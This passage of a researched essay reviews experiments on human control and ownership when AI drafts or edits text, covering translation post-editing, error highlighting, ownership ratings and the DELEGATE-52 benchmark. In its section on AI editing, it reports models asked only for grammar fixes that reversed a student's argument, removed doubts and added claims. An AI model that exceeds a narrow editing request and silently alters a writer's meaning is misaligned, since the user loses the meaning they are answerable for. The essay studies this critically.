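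Instructions can also limit translators' control, whatever interface they use. Translators in the trial were told to keep as much of the machine's text as possible and to make no stylistic changes. Sanchis-Trilles and colleagues describe this as a way to get everyone to apply the same standard. But a translation may then stay close to the machine's version because the translator followed instructions, even if she wanted to rewrite it and could easily have done so.

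The gap in speed later narrowed. A longer CASMACAT study followed five professionals and projected that interactive translation would overtake post-editing after nine or ten weeks of continuous use, but nobody tested this. In 2017 Marina Sánchez Torrón compared the two modes over several weeks using a neural translation system, which produced better output than the older statistical systems. According to Briva-Iglesias's summary of her results, interactive translation was 2% faster on average and took less typing. It led to slightly more fluency errors, but translators rated it more highly and came to prefer it.

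### The 2025 study and its evidence of control

The case that interactive translation keeps people in control rests largely on two recent studies. In *The impact of traditional and interactive post-editing on Machine Translation User Experience*, Briva-Iglesias, O'Brien and Cowan (2023) tested 15 professional translators and concluded that the translators preferred the interactive mode because they were in control of the interaction. Briva-Iglesias then ran a longer study and reached a similar conclusion.

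Eleven professionals with one to four years' experience translated English legal contracts into Spanish over ten working days. They used Lilt, a commercial tool that lets the researcher switch the interactive feature on or off, so both modes used the same system and screen. Each translator did ten interactive sessions and three post-editing sessions, all 45 minutes long. The main comparison uses the first, sixth and tenth days, when translators did one session of each kind in random order.

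| Measure | Post-editing | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Words an hour | 1,359 | 1,579 |
| User experience, from −3 to +3 | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| Fluency, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.89 |
| Adequacy (keeping the source's meaning), out of 4 | 3.74 | 3.76 |

The differences in speed, experience and fluency are statistically significant, but the difference in adequacy is not. The interactive mode was 16% faster overall, contrary to most earlier results. Better machine translation and faster software probably helped, since proposals are worth reading only if they are often right and arrive in time.

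The translators had ten interactive sessions but only three post-editing sessions, which complicates the result for speed. Briva-Iglesias chose this split because they had already post-edited for ten months on average but had never used an interactive system, and the budget did not allow for more sessions. The two modes were about equally fast at the start. Interactive speed then rose from 1,317 to nearly 1,800 words an hour over the ten sessions, while post-editing speed stayed flat over its three. The translators were probably learning something specific to the interactive mode, because getting used to Lilt and to contracts should have sped up their post-editing too. But the study can't show whether post-editing would also have sped up over ten sessions.

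Practice does not explain the higher experience scores, because the gap was already there on the first day, at 1.22 against 0.72. By the tenth day it had grown to 1.63 against 0.79. (The averages of the three days' scores would be about 1.35 and 0.76, a little higher than the means that the paper gives, but the gap is clear either way.)

The scores are a less clear measure of control. They come from a general user-experience questionnaire with 26 pairs of adjectives, such as "annoying" and "enjoyable" or "slow" and "fast", none of which mentions control. The closest are perhaps "unpredictable" and "predictable", and "obstructive" and "supportive". Other pairs, including "usual" and "leading edge", favour whatever is new, and only the interactive mode was new to these translators. All 26 pairs are averaged into one score, which can't separate a sense of control from enjoyment or novelty. So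 the study is good evidence that translators had a better experience when they could steer the machine. A greater sense of control is a reasonable explanation of the scores, but the questionnaire did not test it.

In both modes, a session's experience score had no significant correlation with the fluency, adequacy or speed of the translation. The one significant difference in quality was a fluency gap of 0.02, equivalent to one segment in 50 gaining a single point on the four-point scale. A client would be unlikely to notice it. The adequacy scores are the study's best evidence on whether intent was preserved, and they show no reliable difference between steering the machine and correcting it afterwards.

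### Marking likely errors

Another way to help translators is to keep post-editing as it is but mark where the machine has probably made mistakes. Two studies of this approach tested oversight directly by planting serious errors in the text.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 42 professional translators, 24 of whom did the main post-editing, from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights of possible errors. Others saw highlights from either a model trained on human error annotations or a method that uses the translation system's own uncertainty. That method runs the system several times with random parts of the network switched off, then marks words whose probability varies a lot between runs. A last group saw highlights on passages that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, which showed how well near-ideal highlights might work.

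No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster, but those who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors. Most of them still said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some called the highlights distracting, and some said they had stopped relying on them after noticing unmarked errors.

Highlights also changed how much people edited. Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch changed about a third less. The researchers suspect cultural factors played a part. Each kind of highlight was tested with only three translators in each language, so differences between individuals may also have contributed, although the researchers found the pattern in all the translators they tested.

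van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, added proposed corrections. A language model revised the machine's translation, and the software compared the two versions and highlighted the differences. When the translator hovered over a highlight, the alternative appeared, and a click inserted it. For the question "How to find out if you're flying on a Boeing?", the machine had used the Dutch verb "ontdekken" (discover), and the tool suggested "erachter komen" (find out). Of all these experiments, this is the closest to an AI editing tool, since a person rules on changes one at a time, but the text under revision is still the machine's.

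Eight professionals each edited eight texts of about 200 words. Every text contained two planted errors, such as a missing negation or a serious mistranslation. The tools had no clear effect on average speed or overall quality, but they did affect how many planted errors the translators fixed:

| Help given | Planted errors fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Highlights only | 90.6% |
| Highlights with proposed corrections | 84.4% |

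Five of the eight translators said highlights made no difference to finding errors, while seven said the proposed corrections helped. Six also thought the corrections had made them faster. The translators preferred the corrections, which gave them more explanation than plain highlights, but didn't fix more errors with them. They fixed 90.6% of errors with highlights and 84.4% with corrections, a difference of only about two errors, which is too small to show that corrections did worse.

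These rates are higher than the software's highlights alone could have achieved. The two models missed five and six of the 16 planted errors, and the researchers marked those by hand to test whether correctly placed highlights help. If translators fixed 90.6% of marked errors and 62.5% of unmarked ones, they would fix about 80% overall with only the software's highlights. The real figure could be lower if people check less carefully where they see no highlight, or higher if a few highlights make them more alert throughout.

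### What carries over to other writing

A translator works from a source text that determines what the translation should mean, so a reviewer who has never met her can compare the two and notice a missing "not". The resident writing to her council about the bus lane has no such text if she asks an AI for a letter in a one-line prompt. If the letter leaves out her condition about deliveries, only she can know that it's missing. Human-first editing shares translation's advantage, because her own draft gives her something to check the letter against. But her draft may misstate her view, so it is a weaker standard than a source text, and adequacy scores are weak evidence of how well a tool serves someone who is still working out what she thinks.

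People's tendency to stay close to a machine's first draft also matters more outside translation. A translator who keeps the machine's structure and vocabulary can still convey everything in the source. But when a machine drafts a letter, it also supplies the reasons, so a writer who stays close to the draft may end up with someone else's argument. Measurements of translators can show that people stay close to a draft, but not how this affects their opinions.

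The findings about attention probably carry over better, since they concern how people read text that a machine gives them. Translators may be better placed than most to catch errors, because they are trained to check a text sentence by sentence and have the original beside it. Yet without highlights, the professionals in the study by van Tellingen and colleagues left 37.5% of the planted errors in place, in texts of only 200 words. If the writer in the earlier example based on Horvitz's rule caught unwanted changes at the rate these translators caught planted errors, the threshold for making a change would be about 45%, compared with 25% if she caught them all. She might catch more or fewer changes to her own words, but none of these experiments had the translator write first and the machine propose changes afterwards.

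## Do writers feel the text is theirs when AI edits it rather than drafts it?

The translation experiments all began with a machine's draft, but researchers who study writing have also tested the opposite order. They generally find that people feel more ownership of a text they wrote and an AI revised than of one the AI drafted. It is less clear whether the order itself causes the difference, because an AI that writes first usually writes more.

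### AI revision compared with AI drafts

Gero and colleagues asked 253 people to write a short argumentative essay. Everyone produced an outline, a draft and a revision, and the researchers varied which step, if any, came with AI help. One group had help with planning. Another revised drafts that AI had written from their outlines. A third wrote their own drafts and then received AI suggestions for improving them, which is human-first editing. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel this piece of writing is truly mine".

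Planning help lowered writers' sense of ownership slightly, revision help lowered it somewhat more, and an AI draft lowered it most, by 1.65 points. When Gero and colleagues asked how much of the essay came from the AI, participants who revised an AI draft attributed 57% of the text and 27% of the ideas to the AI. Those who had planning or revision help attributed 10% to 24% of the text and 11% to 16% of the ideas to it.

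The 27% is surprising because those participants had written the outline themselves, yet they credited the AI with more ideas than people whose AI had helped them plan. But an outline leaves a lot out. If the resident's outline for her council letter says only "shops lose parking", a model has to invent the reason this matters, an example and perhaps a reply to an objection. People may also find it hard to separate an idea from the fluent sentence that expresses it. One participant said "The ideas were mine, but what resulted was not". Planning help had only a small effect on participants' sense of ownership, but this may be partly because they often ignored the AI's planning suggestions.

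An earlier experiment found a similar difference. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had 379 people write an essay or a story of 200 to 250 words. In the editing mode, the person wrote the text and could send any sentence or paragraph to ChatGPT. A hidden prompt instructed the model to polish the text without adding anything new, and the writer decided whether to use the result. In the drafting mode, ChatGPT wrote the first version. The person then asked for changes and assembled the final text from the AI's words and their own.

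Li and colleagues found that people who worked from AI drafts felt significantly less ownership than people who wrote alone, for both essays and stories. People who had AI editing did not differ significantly in ownership from those who wrote alone. Among essay writers, those with AI drafts also enjoyed the work less than those with AI editing and felt less able to express what they wanted to.

However, participants chose whether to use AI. Each was randomly offered either AI editing or AI drafting, and could accept it for a randomly set payment between $1.50 and $4.50 or write alone for $3. People who accepted an AI draft, sometimes for less money, may have cared less about the text from the start. If so, they would have reported less ownership whatever the AI did. Li and colleagues adjusted for pay, confidence in writing, familiarity with ChatGPT and demographic differences, but not for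 how much each person cared about the essay. The later experiment assigned people to groups at random and also found the largest loss of ownership with AI drafts, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A third experiment used tasks closer to office work. Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and two colleagues gave writing tasks to about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, according to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. Some wrote without AI, some used AI to work on their own ideas, and some copied and pasted the AI's response. The second group wrote a draft by hand before asking the AI to refine it, according to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a training page about using AI at work.

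Copying reduced people's sense of ownership by nearly 20% compared with writing without AI. It also reduced their confidence in their own ability, and how meaningful they found the work, by nearly 10%. The group that drafted first did not differ meaningfully from the group without AI on any of these measures.

Everyone then did a second task without AI. The people who had copied still said they felt less confident and found the work less meaningful. After the first task, their enjoyment and satisfaction had been up to 29% higher than the manual writers', but after the second, their satisfaction was 21% lower. Drafting first and then using AI protected people against this drop. The experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show whether the effect would last for days or fade after a little practice.

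This is good evidence that people can use AI to refine their own draft without losing their sense of ownership. It is weaker evidence about who should write first, because the participants who pasted in an AI's answer did almost none of the writing. That is closer to autonomous generation than to AI-first drafting. Participants who spent ten minutes rewriting an AI draft might have felt more ownership.

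### Does order matter more than amount?

Kim and colleagues, who built the reply-writing tool PeerPen, suggest that who contributes first matters more than how much each contributes. One participant described a "50-50 effort" with the AI, and felt most secure about ownership when writing a reply first and then using the AI to strengthen it. Two others felt they were cleaning up the system's text, and one of them said the reverse would have worked better.

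These remarks come from three people, one of whom was describing an imagined way of working. Kim and colleagues also report that participants' sense of ownership depended on how much of the final reply came from them.

It is hard to tell from the larger experiments whether writers' sense of ownership depends on when the AI contributes or on how much. Gero and colleagues found that ownership fell as the AI contributed more text and ideas, and the group with AI drafts had the most of both. Revising an AI draft may not reduce the AI's contribution much. *Write the bad first draft yourself* reports that, in the same experiment, people changed an AI draft more than others changed their own prose, yet about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences survived.

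Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, kept the order the same in three of their conditions. They asked 486 people to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. In these three conditions, participants wrote an initial idea before the AI did anything. The AI then helped in one of three ways:

- It asked questions. First it offered facts about the part and an analogy from another field, to help the person think of alternatives. Then it asked questions about the idea the person had chosen.
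- It gave tips. It suggested alternative ideas and ways to develop them, and the person did the rewriting.
- It refined the idea itself. The person could edit the result before submitting it.

A fourth group used an ordinary chatbot however they liked, and a fifth had no AI. Four people with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness.

| Help from AI | Ownership, out of 7 | Quality of idea | Mental effort, out of 100 |
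|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.11 | 2.68 | 57.4 |
| Asks questions | 5.71 | 2.96 | 60.0 |
| Gives tips | 5.24 | 2.78 | 58.3 |
| Refines the idea itself | 5.03 | 3.11 | 40.9 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.99 | 2.70 | 50.0 |

Participants felt significantly more ownership when the AI asked questions than when it refined the idea, but not when it gave tips. Maier and colleagues describe the questions as preserving ownership. Average ownership with questions was still 0.4 points lower than among people without AI, and given the spread of the answers, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

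So writing first does not guarantee a strong sense of ownership. But in the condition where the AI refined the idea, the researchers limited the initial idea to ten words, which is closer to a prompt than to a draft, so that the model would do most of the creative work. They closely examined 20 conversations from this condition, and in 18 of them the person accepted the AI's version without developing it further. People in the question condition added much more. One participant proposed using car cameras for video calls, then developed the idea into a personal security system after the AI mentioned that the cameras could work in low light and infrared.

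The researchers repeated the experiment with 640 people, who had to invent a product under £40 for university students. This time, participants in every condition could use up to 15 words for their initial idea. People who answered the AI's questions again felt more ownership than people whose idea the AI refined, by about half a standard deviation. In a new condition, the AI refined the idea in stages. Participants picked one of three suggestions, then chose between that and two more, and could edit the final text. They felt 1.33 standard deviations less ownership than the people who answered questions. They also felt less ownership than people whose idea the AI refined in one step, even though they had made more choices, perhaps because choosing repeatedly among the AI's ideas took them further from their own.

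That result is a reason for caution about editing tools that rely on accept and reject buttons, and a reason to doubt that the order of writing alone explains the earlier findings. The evidence better fits the view that people feel a text is theirs to the extent that its ideas and words come from them, and that writing first helps mainly because it usually increases their share. Testing this properly would require keeping the AI's share constant while varying who writes first, which none of these experiments did.

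What counts as a large share also depends on the kind of writing. Reza and colleagues found that writers care most about contributing the ideas and the plan when the purpose is to explain something, but want more control over the wording and revision when style and voice matter most. Someone writing to the council about parking might be happy for an AI to rephrase her sentences, since her view is what matters. A poet might prefer an AI that proposes subjects and leaves every line alone, because human-first editing lets the AI change the most personal part of the work.

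### Signing a text that feels like someone else's

People also put their names to texts that do not feel like theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had participants use GPT-3, an early large language model, to produce postcards about a trip to New York. Participants generally did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI's text, but they often left the AI out when they declared who had written it. The researchers named this the AI ghostwriter effect.

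The researchers ran two studies, with 30 and 96 participants. Adapting the AI's text to the individual user did not change the effect, so a text meant to sound like someone may still not feel like theirs. Having more influence over the text did increase their sense of ownership. When the second study compared the AI with a supposedly human ghostwriter, participants were more likely to regard the human as the text's owner, and the gap between the felt owner and the declared author was larger than with the AI. Participants gave similar reasons for not crediting either one, so leaving out the AI seems to be part of the much older habit of not crediting ghostwriters.

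Studying postcards may exaggerate the effect, because people don't expect a postcard to list its contributors, and a signature may only show who it is from. Authorship matters more when someone has to answer for what the text contains. The studies also took place before journals and other publishers adopted rules about crediting AI.

Li and colleagues asked participants whether they would take responsibility if a critic found problems in their article. People who wrote essays from AI drafts were less willing to take responsibility for deceptive content, invasion of privacy, or bias than people who wrote alone. For stories, the difference was significant only for deceptive content. If the same people would also sign their work without mentioning the AI, as Draxler's participants often did, readers would hold them responsible for claims they don't feel responsible for. No experiment here tested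 both responsibility and disclosure in the same people, but a workplace that lets staff send AI drafts under their own names should expect some of them to feel less responsible for what they send.

### What an ownership rating measures

Ownership ratings are good evidence of how people feel about a text, but they are harder to use as evidence of control, partly because people's answers depend on what they are asked. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to write either a thank-you letter or a reflection on things they were grateful for. For about half of them, an AI asked questions in a side panel after 20 seconds without typing, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. The others received inline suggestions after a pause of about a second. For example, after "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", the AI might suggest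 "thank you for always being there for me".

On standard rating scales, the kind of AI help made no significant difference to ownership, control, or how well the text matched what people had wanted to express. Participants also rated ownership on a slider from "Me" to "AI", and those who had received questions attributed significantly more of it to themselves than those who had received inline suggestions. Similar sliders for control and for who had led the work showed no significant difference.

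People might feel that a letter of thanks to their father is their own whichever tool helped them write it, so a plain ownership rating may vary little between tools. With the slider, people compare their contribution with the AI's, and that comparison can shift even if their attachment to the letter does not. Both measures are reasonable, but a company could choose the plain rating and report that its inline suggestions had no effect on ownership, while a critic could choose the slider and report that they weakened it.

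Among people who received inline suggestions, those who accepted more felt less ownership and control but rated the tool more highly. Bui and colleagues did not control how many suggestions each person accepted, so this doesn't prove that accepting them caused the loss. People who were less involved in the writing may have accepted more. The result does show that satisfaction with a tool is a poor measure of ownership or control, as do the professionals who enjoyed copying AI text.

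Ownership ratings may partly reflect effort. *Does AI-assisted labor change how earnings are spent?* describes an experiment in which people did copywriting for a small flat fee. Those with AI assistance reported less effort and less ownership. In one of the AI-assisted groups, people who spent longer on the task tended to feel more ownership (r = 0.40), with time accounting for about 16% of the variation in ownership. Maier and colleagues found a weaker link, with mental effort accounting for only about 3%. Even a modest link makes ownership a less reliable measure of control, because a slow, awkward tool could make people feel more ownership without giving them more say over the result.

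People also misjudge how much of a text is in their own voice. *Write the bad first draft yourself* describes a 2026 experiment by Baumler and colleagues, in which 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies, to sound like themselves. The editing moved the drafts towards each person's style, but the results were still much closer to the model's style than the person's unaided writing was. Yet participants rated the edited drafts as sounding just as much like them as their unaided writing did. People can therefore sincerely feel that a text is theirs even when much of the AI's style remains.

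Feeling ownership of a text can still affect what people do. The same page describes an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which some people wrote personal goals based on their own reflections, while others retyped goals that an AI had written from their reflections. The AI's goals scored much higher on the researchers' measure of quality. But two weeks later, 72.8% of the people who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI goals. The difference in ownership accounted for about a third of the effect. In the copywriting experiment, the researchers detected no change in how people spent the money they had earned, though the sum was small. Ownership probably matters more when people have to act on the text, as with a goal or a plan, than when they only have to hand it over.

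None of these ownership experiments inserted unwanted AI edits to test whether writers would reject them. A buyer can therefore learn from a high ownership rating that a tool's users feel attached to their work, but very little about how well they supervise the AI.

### The trade-off with quality

In the experiment by Gero and colleagues, AI drafting reduced people's sense of ownership the most but also produced the best essays. On a nine-point scale based on the marking criteria for IELTS, an English-language exam, essays that began as AI drafts averaged 7.27, compared with 5.85 for those with AI planning help, 5.79 for those with AI revision, and 5.69 for those without AI. AI revision also reduced ownership, but it raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while an AI draft raised it by almost 1.6. Participants used the AI's suggestions for revision but regarded most of them as minor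 surface changes.

This result is awkward for supporters of human-first editing, who often assume that it offers most of the benefit of AI with fewer drawbacks. Li and colleagues found a clearer benefit in grammar and spelling, where both AI editing and AI drafting reduced mistakes. Neither had a significant effect on how coherent the texts were. For essays, AI drafting also saved time, but editing did not. *Write the bad first draft yourself* acknowledges the case against its advice. In a 2023 experiment with 453 professionals, access to a chat assistant reduced the time they took by 40% and improved the graded quality of their work by 18%.

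People seem willing to give up some ownership for these benefits. Li and colleagues estimated from the job offers participants accepted that the average person would give up $0.85 of the $3 fee to have an AI draft, but only $0.10 to have AI editing. For stories, the figures were $1.24 and $0.06. Participants who were confident in their creative writing would have wanted an extra $0.36 to accept AI editing on a story. These estimates come from people writing short texts for a small fee, who chose after watching a two-minute video, before they knew how working with the AI would feel. They might pay less for a draft of something they cared about.

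The trade-off also depends on what the AI does. In the first experiment by Maier and colleagues, having the AI refine the idea raised quality by 0.43 points and lowered ownership by 1.08 compared with using no AI. When the AI asked questions instead, quality rose about two-thirds as much and ownership fell little more than a third as much. The ordinary chatbot reduced ownership as much as refinement did but had almost no effect on quality. In the second experiment, questions and one-step refinement improved quality by almost exactly the same amount, about half a standard deviation, but questions left people with more ownership. The questions took more mental effort.

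A designer could therefore choose a tool that asks questions over one that rewrites, if users will put up with the effort. Many will not, especially for a message they expect nobody to read twice. The balance between AI drafting and AI editing may also shift as models improve. These experiments used models that have since been surpassed, including GPT-3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A stronger model would probably write better drafts, but it might also find deeper problems in a human draft than did the revision tool that raised essay scores by only 0.1 points.

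The quality scores also don't measure whether a text said what the writer meant, because raters judged essays against general criteria and ideas for their originality and usefulness. They also judged each piece separately, so they could not mark a text down for resembling the others. Li and colleagues found that essays and stories based on AI drafts were more alike than those people wrote alone, and Maier and colleagues found that ideas the AI had refined in one step were more alike than ideas people developed by answering questions. If a hundred residents used the same AI to draft letters about the bus lane, each letter might be better than its author could have written alone, but the council could learn less from the letters about what residents think.

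## Does AI editing keep the writer's meaning?

Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI revisions of student essays with the students' own revisions. This comparison is more direct evidence of whether AI editing preserves meaning than ownership ratings, which can't settle the question.

### Eighty-six essays, revised twice

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert gave each student feedback on the wording and argument, and the student revised the draft. For a paper published in March 2026, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to smaller, cheaper models from three leading companies: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku.

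Each model revised the essays under five instructions:

| Name in the paper | What the instruction asked for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas |

The name "minimal" is misleading, because the paper describes those edits as making only necessary corrections, but the instruction asked for a rewrite. Completion and expansion require new material, so a large change there doesn't mean the model edited badly. The grammar instruction is the fairest test of whether a model can preserve a writer's meaning, although it didn't tell the models to leave everything else unchanged.

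The researchers plotted each essay's embedding, its numerical position among other texts, and drew an arrow from the draft to each revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and pointed roughly the same way, towards a region that contained no human essay.

The models also changed more of the vocabulary than the students did. On the Jensen-Shannon scale, which runs from 0 (identical word frequencies) to 1, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and the three models' "minimal" rewrites averaged between 0.57 and 0.62. Under the general instruction, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models' cuts probably removed many first-person phrases,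 such as "I think" and "my roommate".

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training may explain the common direction. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which rewards text that most readers like. Nothing in that process rewards preserving a particular writer's meaning. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

### A grammar edit that reversed the argument

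The clearest evidence that meaning changed comes from the essays themselves. One student ended with two sentences that contained no grammatical errors. Claude Haiku, under the grammar instruction, changed them as follows:

| Student's draft | Claude Haiku's version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "would cause lingering tension" | "would cause tension and last until production costs are reduced" | Adds a claim about when the transition will end |
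| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Reverses the comparison |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Removes a doubt |
| (nothing) | "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages" | Adds a condition, and assumes the advantages are real |

The reversed comparison is the most serious change. The student thought America was not ready because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. In the edited version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion. A writer skimming for grammar could easily approve the new clause because it has the same structure as the old one and sounds just as sensible.

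Removing "perhaps" makes the student sound more certain, as removing "probably" did in the resident's letter about the bus lane. But the final addition weakens the student's opposition, because it makes readiness a question of timing. The claim about production costs may have come from elsewhere in the essay or from the expert's feedback, but adding it still goes beyond correcting grammar.

A second essay shows that the feedback can't explain every change. The student argued that hackers and faulty software would make self-driving cars dangerous, and concluded that the cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". The student kept that sentence word for word after reading the expert's comments. In its grammar edit, GPT-5 mini wrote that the cars "are likely to be" a hindrance "in the near term". It also ended the essay by recommending that cautious testing continue, whereas the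 student had recommended improving ordinary cars and educating drivers.

A third essay shows why human revision should not be the standard of faithfulness. The student began with a friend's car accident, weighed both sides, and said only that they were wary of self-driving cars and would not buy one. After the feedback, the student added a new thesis, that society should not popularise the cars at all, and new arguments about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit stayed much closer to the original position. But the student, unlike the model, was entitled to change the argument, so a revision can depart a long way from a draft without distorting what the writer means.

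These examples show that a model can change a writer's conclusion when asked to fix the grammar. The paper's statistics on these essays don't measure how often this happens. They cover things like distance, vocabulary and tone.

### What distance can and can't measure

The main finding therefore depends on whether a longer arrow means a bigger change in meaning. It may not, because a change of tone alone can move an embedding. An edit can also change the meaning but produce only a short arrow. For example, changing "would want to see" to "look forward to seeing" in the resident's letter would probably move the embedding very little, even though the edit removes her condition.

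To make the maps, the researchers reduced each embedding from hundreds of numbers to the two dimensions along which the essays differ most. If the AI versions all share a polished style, that style can easily dominate the map and make the arrows line up.

The size of the shifts also depended heavily on whether the models received the expert's feedback. Using one embedding program, Abdulhai and colleagues found average shifts of 0.010 to 0.013 for grammar edits made without the feedback. With it, the average shift was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. One would expect this if a model told to revise for grammar also tried to act on comments about the argument. A careful human copy-editor might do the same if a client gave them those comments.

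The contrast between instructions is larger still. These are the shifts without feedback, measured with a different embedding program called MiniLM, whose figures are not comparable with those above:

| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Rewrite at a similar length ("minimal") | 0.347 | 0.240 |

The rewrites moved the essays five to nine times as far as the grammar edits did. So the paper's claim that even minimal edits cause large shifts is mostly a finding about rewriting. A writer who asks only for corrections can expect much less drift, though the examples above show that corrections can still reverse a comparison.

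Newer and larger models still change a writer's style. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, under three instructions: improve the story while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice, or simply rewrite it. All three models moved 13 measures of style in the same direction. They used fewer first-person pronouns and contractions, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32% but did not alter their direction. That instruction did more to stop the models from adding literary flourishes than to protect the plain features they tend to remove.

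van Nuenen nevertheless concluded that the rewrites changed the form of the stories far more than their content, and based this on the same MiniLM program that Abdulhai and colleagues used. The measure was cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1. On average, the rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 against the originals, while random pairs of stories scored 0.22.

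Two papers thus used the same tool on AI revisions, but one took the distance as evidence that the meaning had changed, and the other took the closeness as evidence that it had been preserved. Neither inference is safe. A score of 0.90 shows that the rewrite is still recognisably the same story, unlike a random story, but not that every claim survived. Van Nuenen also found that the models cut words that express causes, such as "because", and replaced explicit reasoning with more abstract summary. If someone writes that she left a job because of her manager, and the rewrite states both facts without linking them, the story has lost a claim even if its embedding has hardly changed.

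Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this weakness by comparing general-purpose similarity measures with scoring programs they had written for particular kinds of document. Embeddings tended to give high scores to documents that looked much like the originals but contained consequential errors. No general measure did well on the harder cases, in which the two documents were of similar length. Even the best measure, the scores from GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores.

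The most convincing test for a writer's own prose would be to list the claims in each draft, including its doubts and conditions, and have people check which are still there after the edit. This is slow, but it measures what the writer cares about.

### Why heavy AI users wrote more neutral essays

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, a small model, to use however they liked. They then divided the 55 into 27 heavy users and 28 people who had generated less than 40% of their text with the model, according to their own estimates and the chat records. Twelve of those 28 had refused to generate any.

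GPT-4o labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase. For example, if 30 in every 100 essays written without AI had been neutral, about 51 in every 100 essays by heavy users would have been. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone.

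Access to the model was assigned randomly, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more inclined to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but it would group heavy users with people who barely used the model.

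Before the task, the researchers asked participants about their attitudes to AI and confidence in writing, but not about their views on money and happiness, so they can't tell whether a neutral essay misrepresented its author. In one published conversation, the model offered a list of ideas, and the participant then asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring happiness. The model may have encouraged this position, but the participant chose it. Another participant asked the model for an objective opening, then a more subjective view, and then a way to combine the two.

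In most of this work, the AI wrote the first draft instead of editing a person's. Some of the lighter users wrote a draft and asked for feedback. As a group, the lighter users resembled the people without AI in how they rated their essays and where the essays fell on the embedding map. One lighter user adopted the model's suggested opening almost word for word, but their draft had already said that the answer might depend on other factors in a person's life, so the balanced conclusion didn't come from the model. These results fit the idea that people who do more of the writing themselves keep more of their meaning, but self-selection affects this comparison too.

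Röttger and colleagues found that AI help with paragraphs about politics made people seem more opinionated, so AI models don't always make writing more neutral. Whether they make it more or less neutral probably depends on the task, the model and the instruction.

### What happens after 20 unchecked edits

Documents often go through many rounds of changes, and a mistake in one round can carry over into the next. Laban and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, built a test called DELEGATE-52 to measure how much of a document survives these rounds. It covers 52 professional fields, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and sheet music. They ran it on 19 models.

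Checking every edit by hand would require experts in all 52 fields, so the researchers used pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model received the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit, and split them into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a fresh session, it merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts. A full test consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 interactions.

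A program specific to each field then scored the result from 0 to 100. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, because the amount is the same, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score sharply. This comes much closer to measuring meaning than an embedding does, but it works best for documents with a clear structure. The method also excludes open-ended requests such as "improve the style", since no instruction could reliably undo them.

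The three best models scored as follows:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

The best models of the time had final scores averaging about 75, hence the paper's claim that even they corrupted 25% of a document's content. That figure is a loss of 25 points on weighted scales, which is not quite the same as a quarter of the words being wrong. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50 points.

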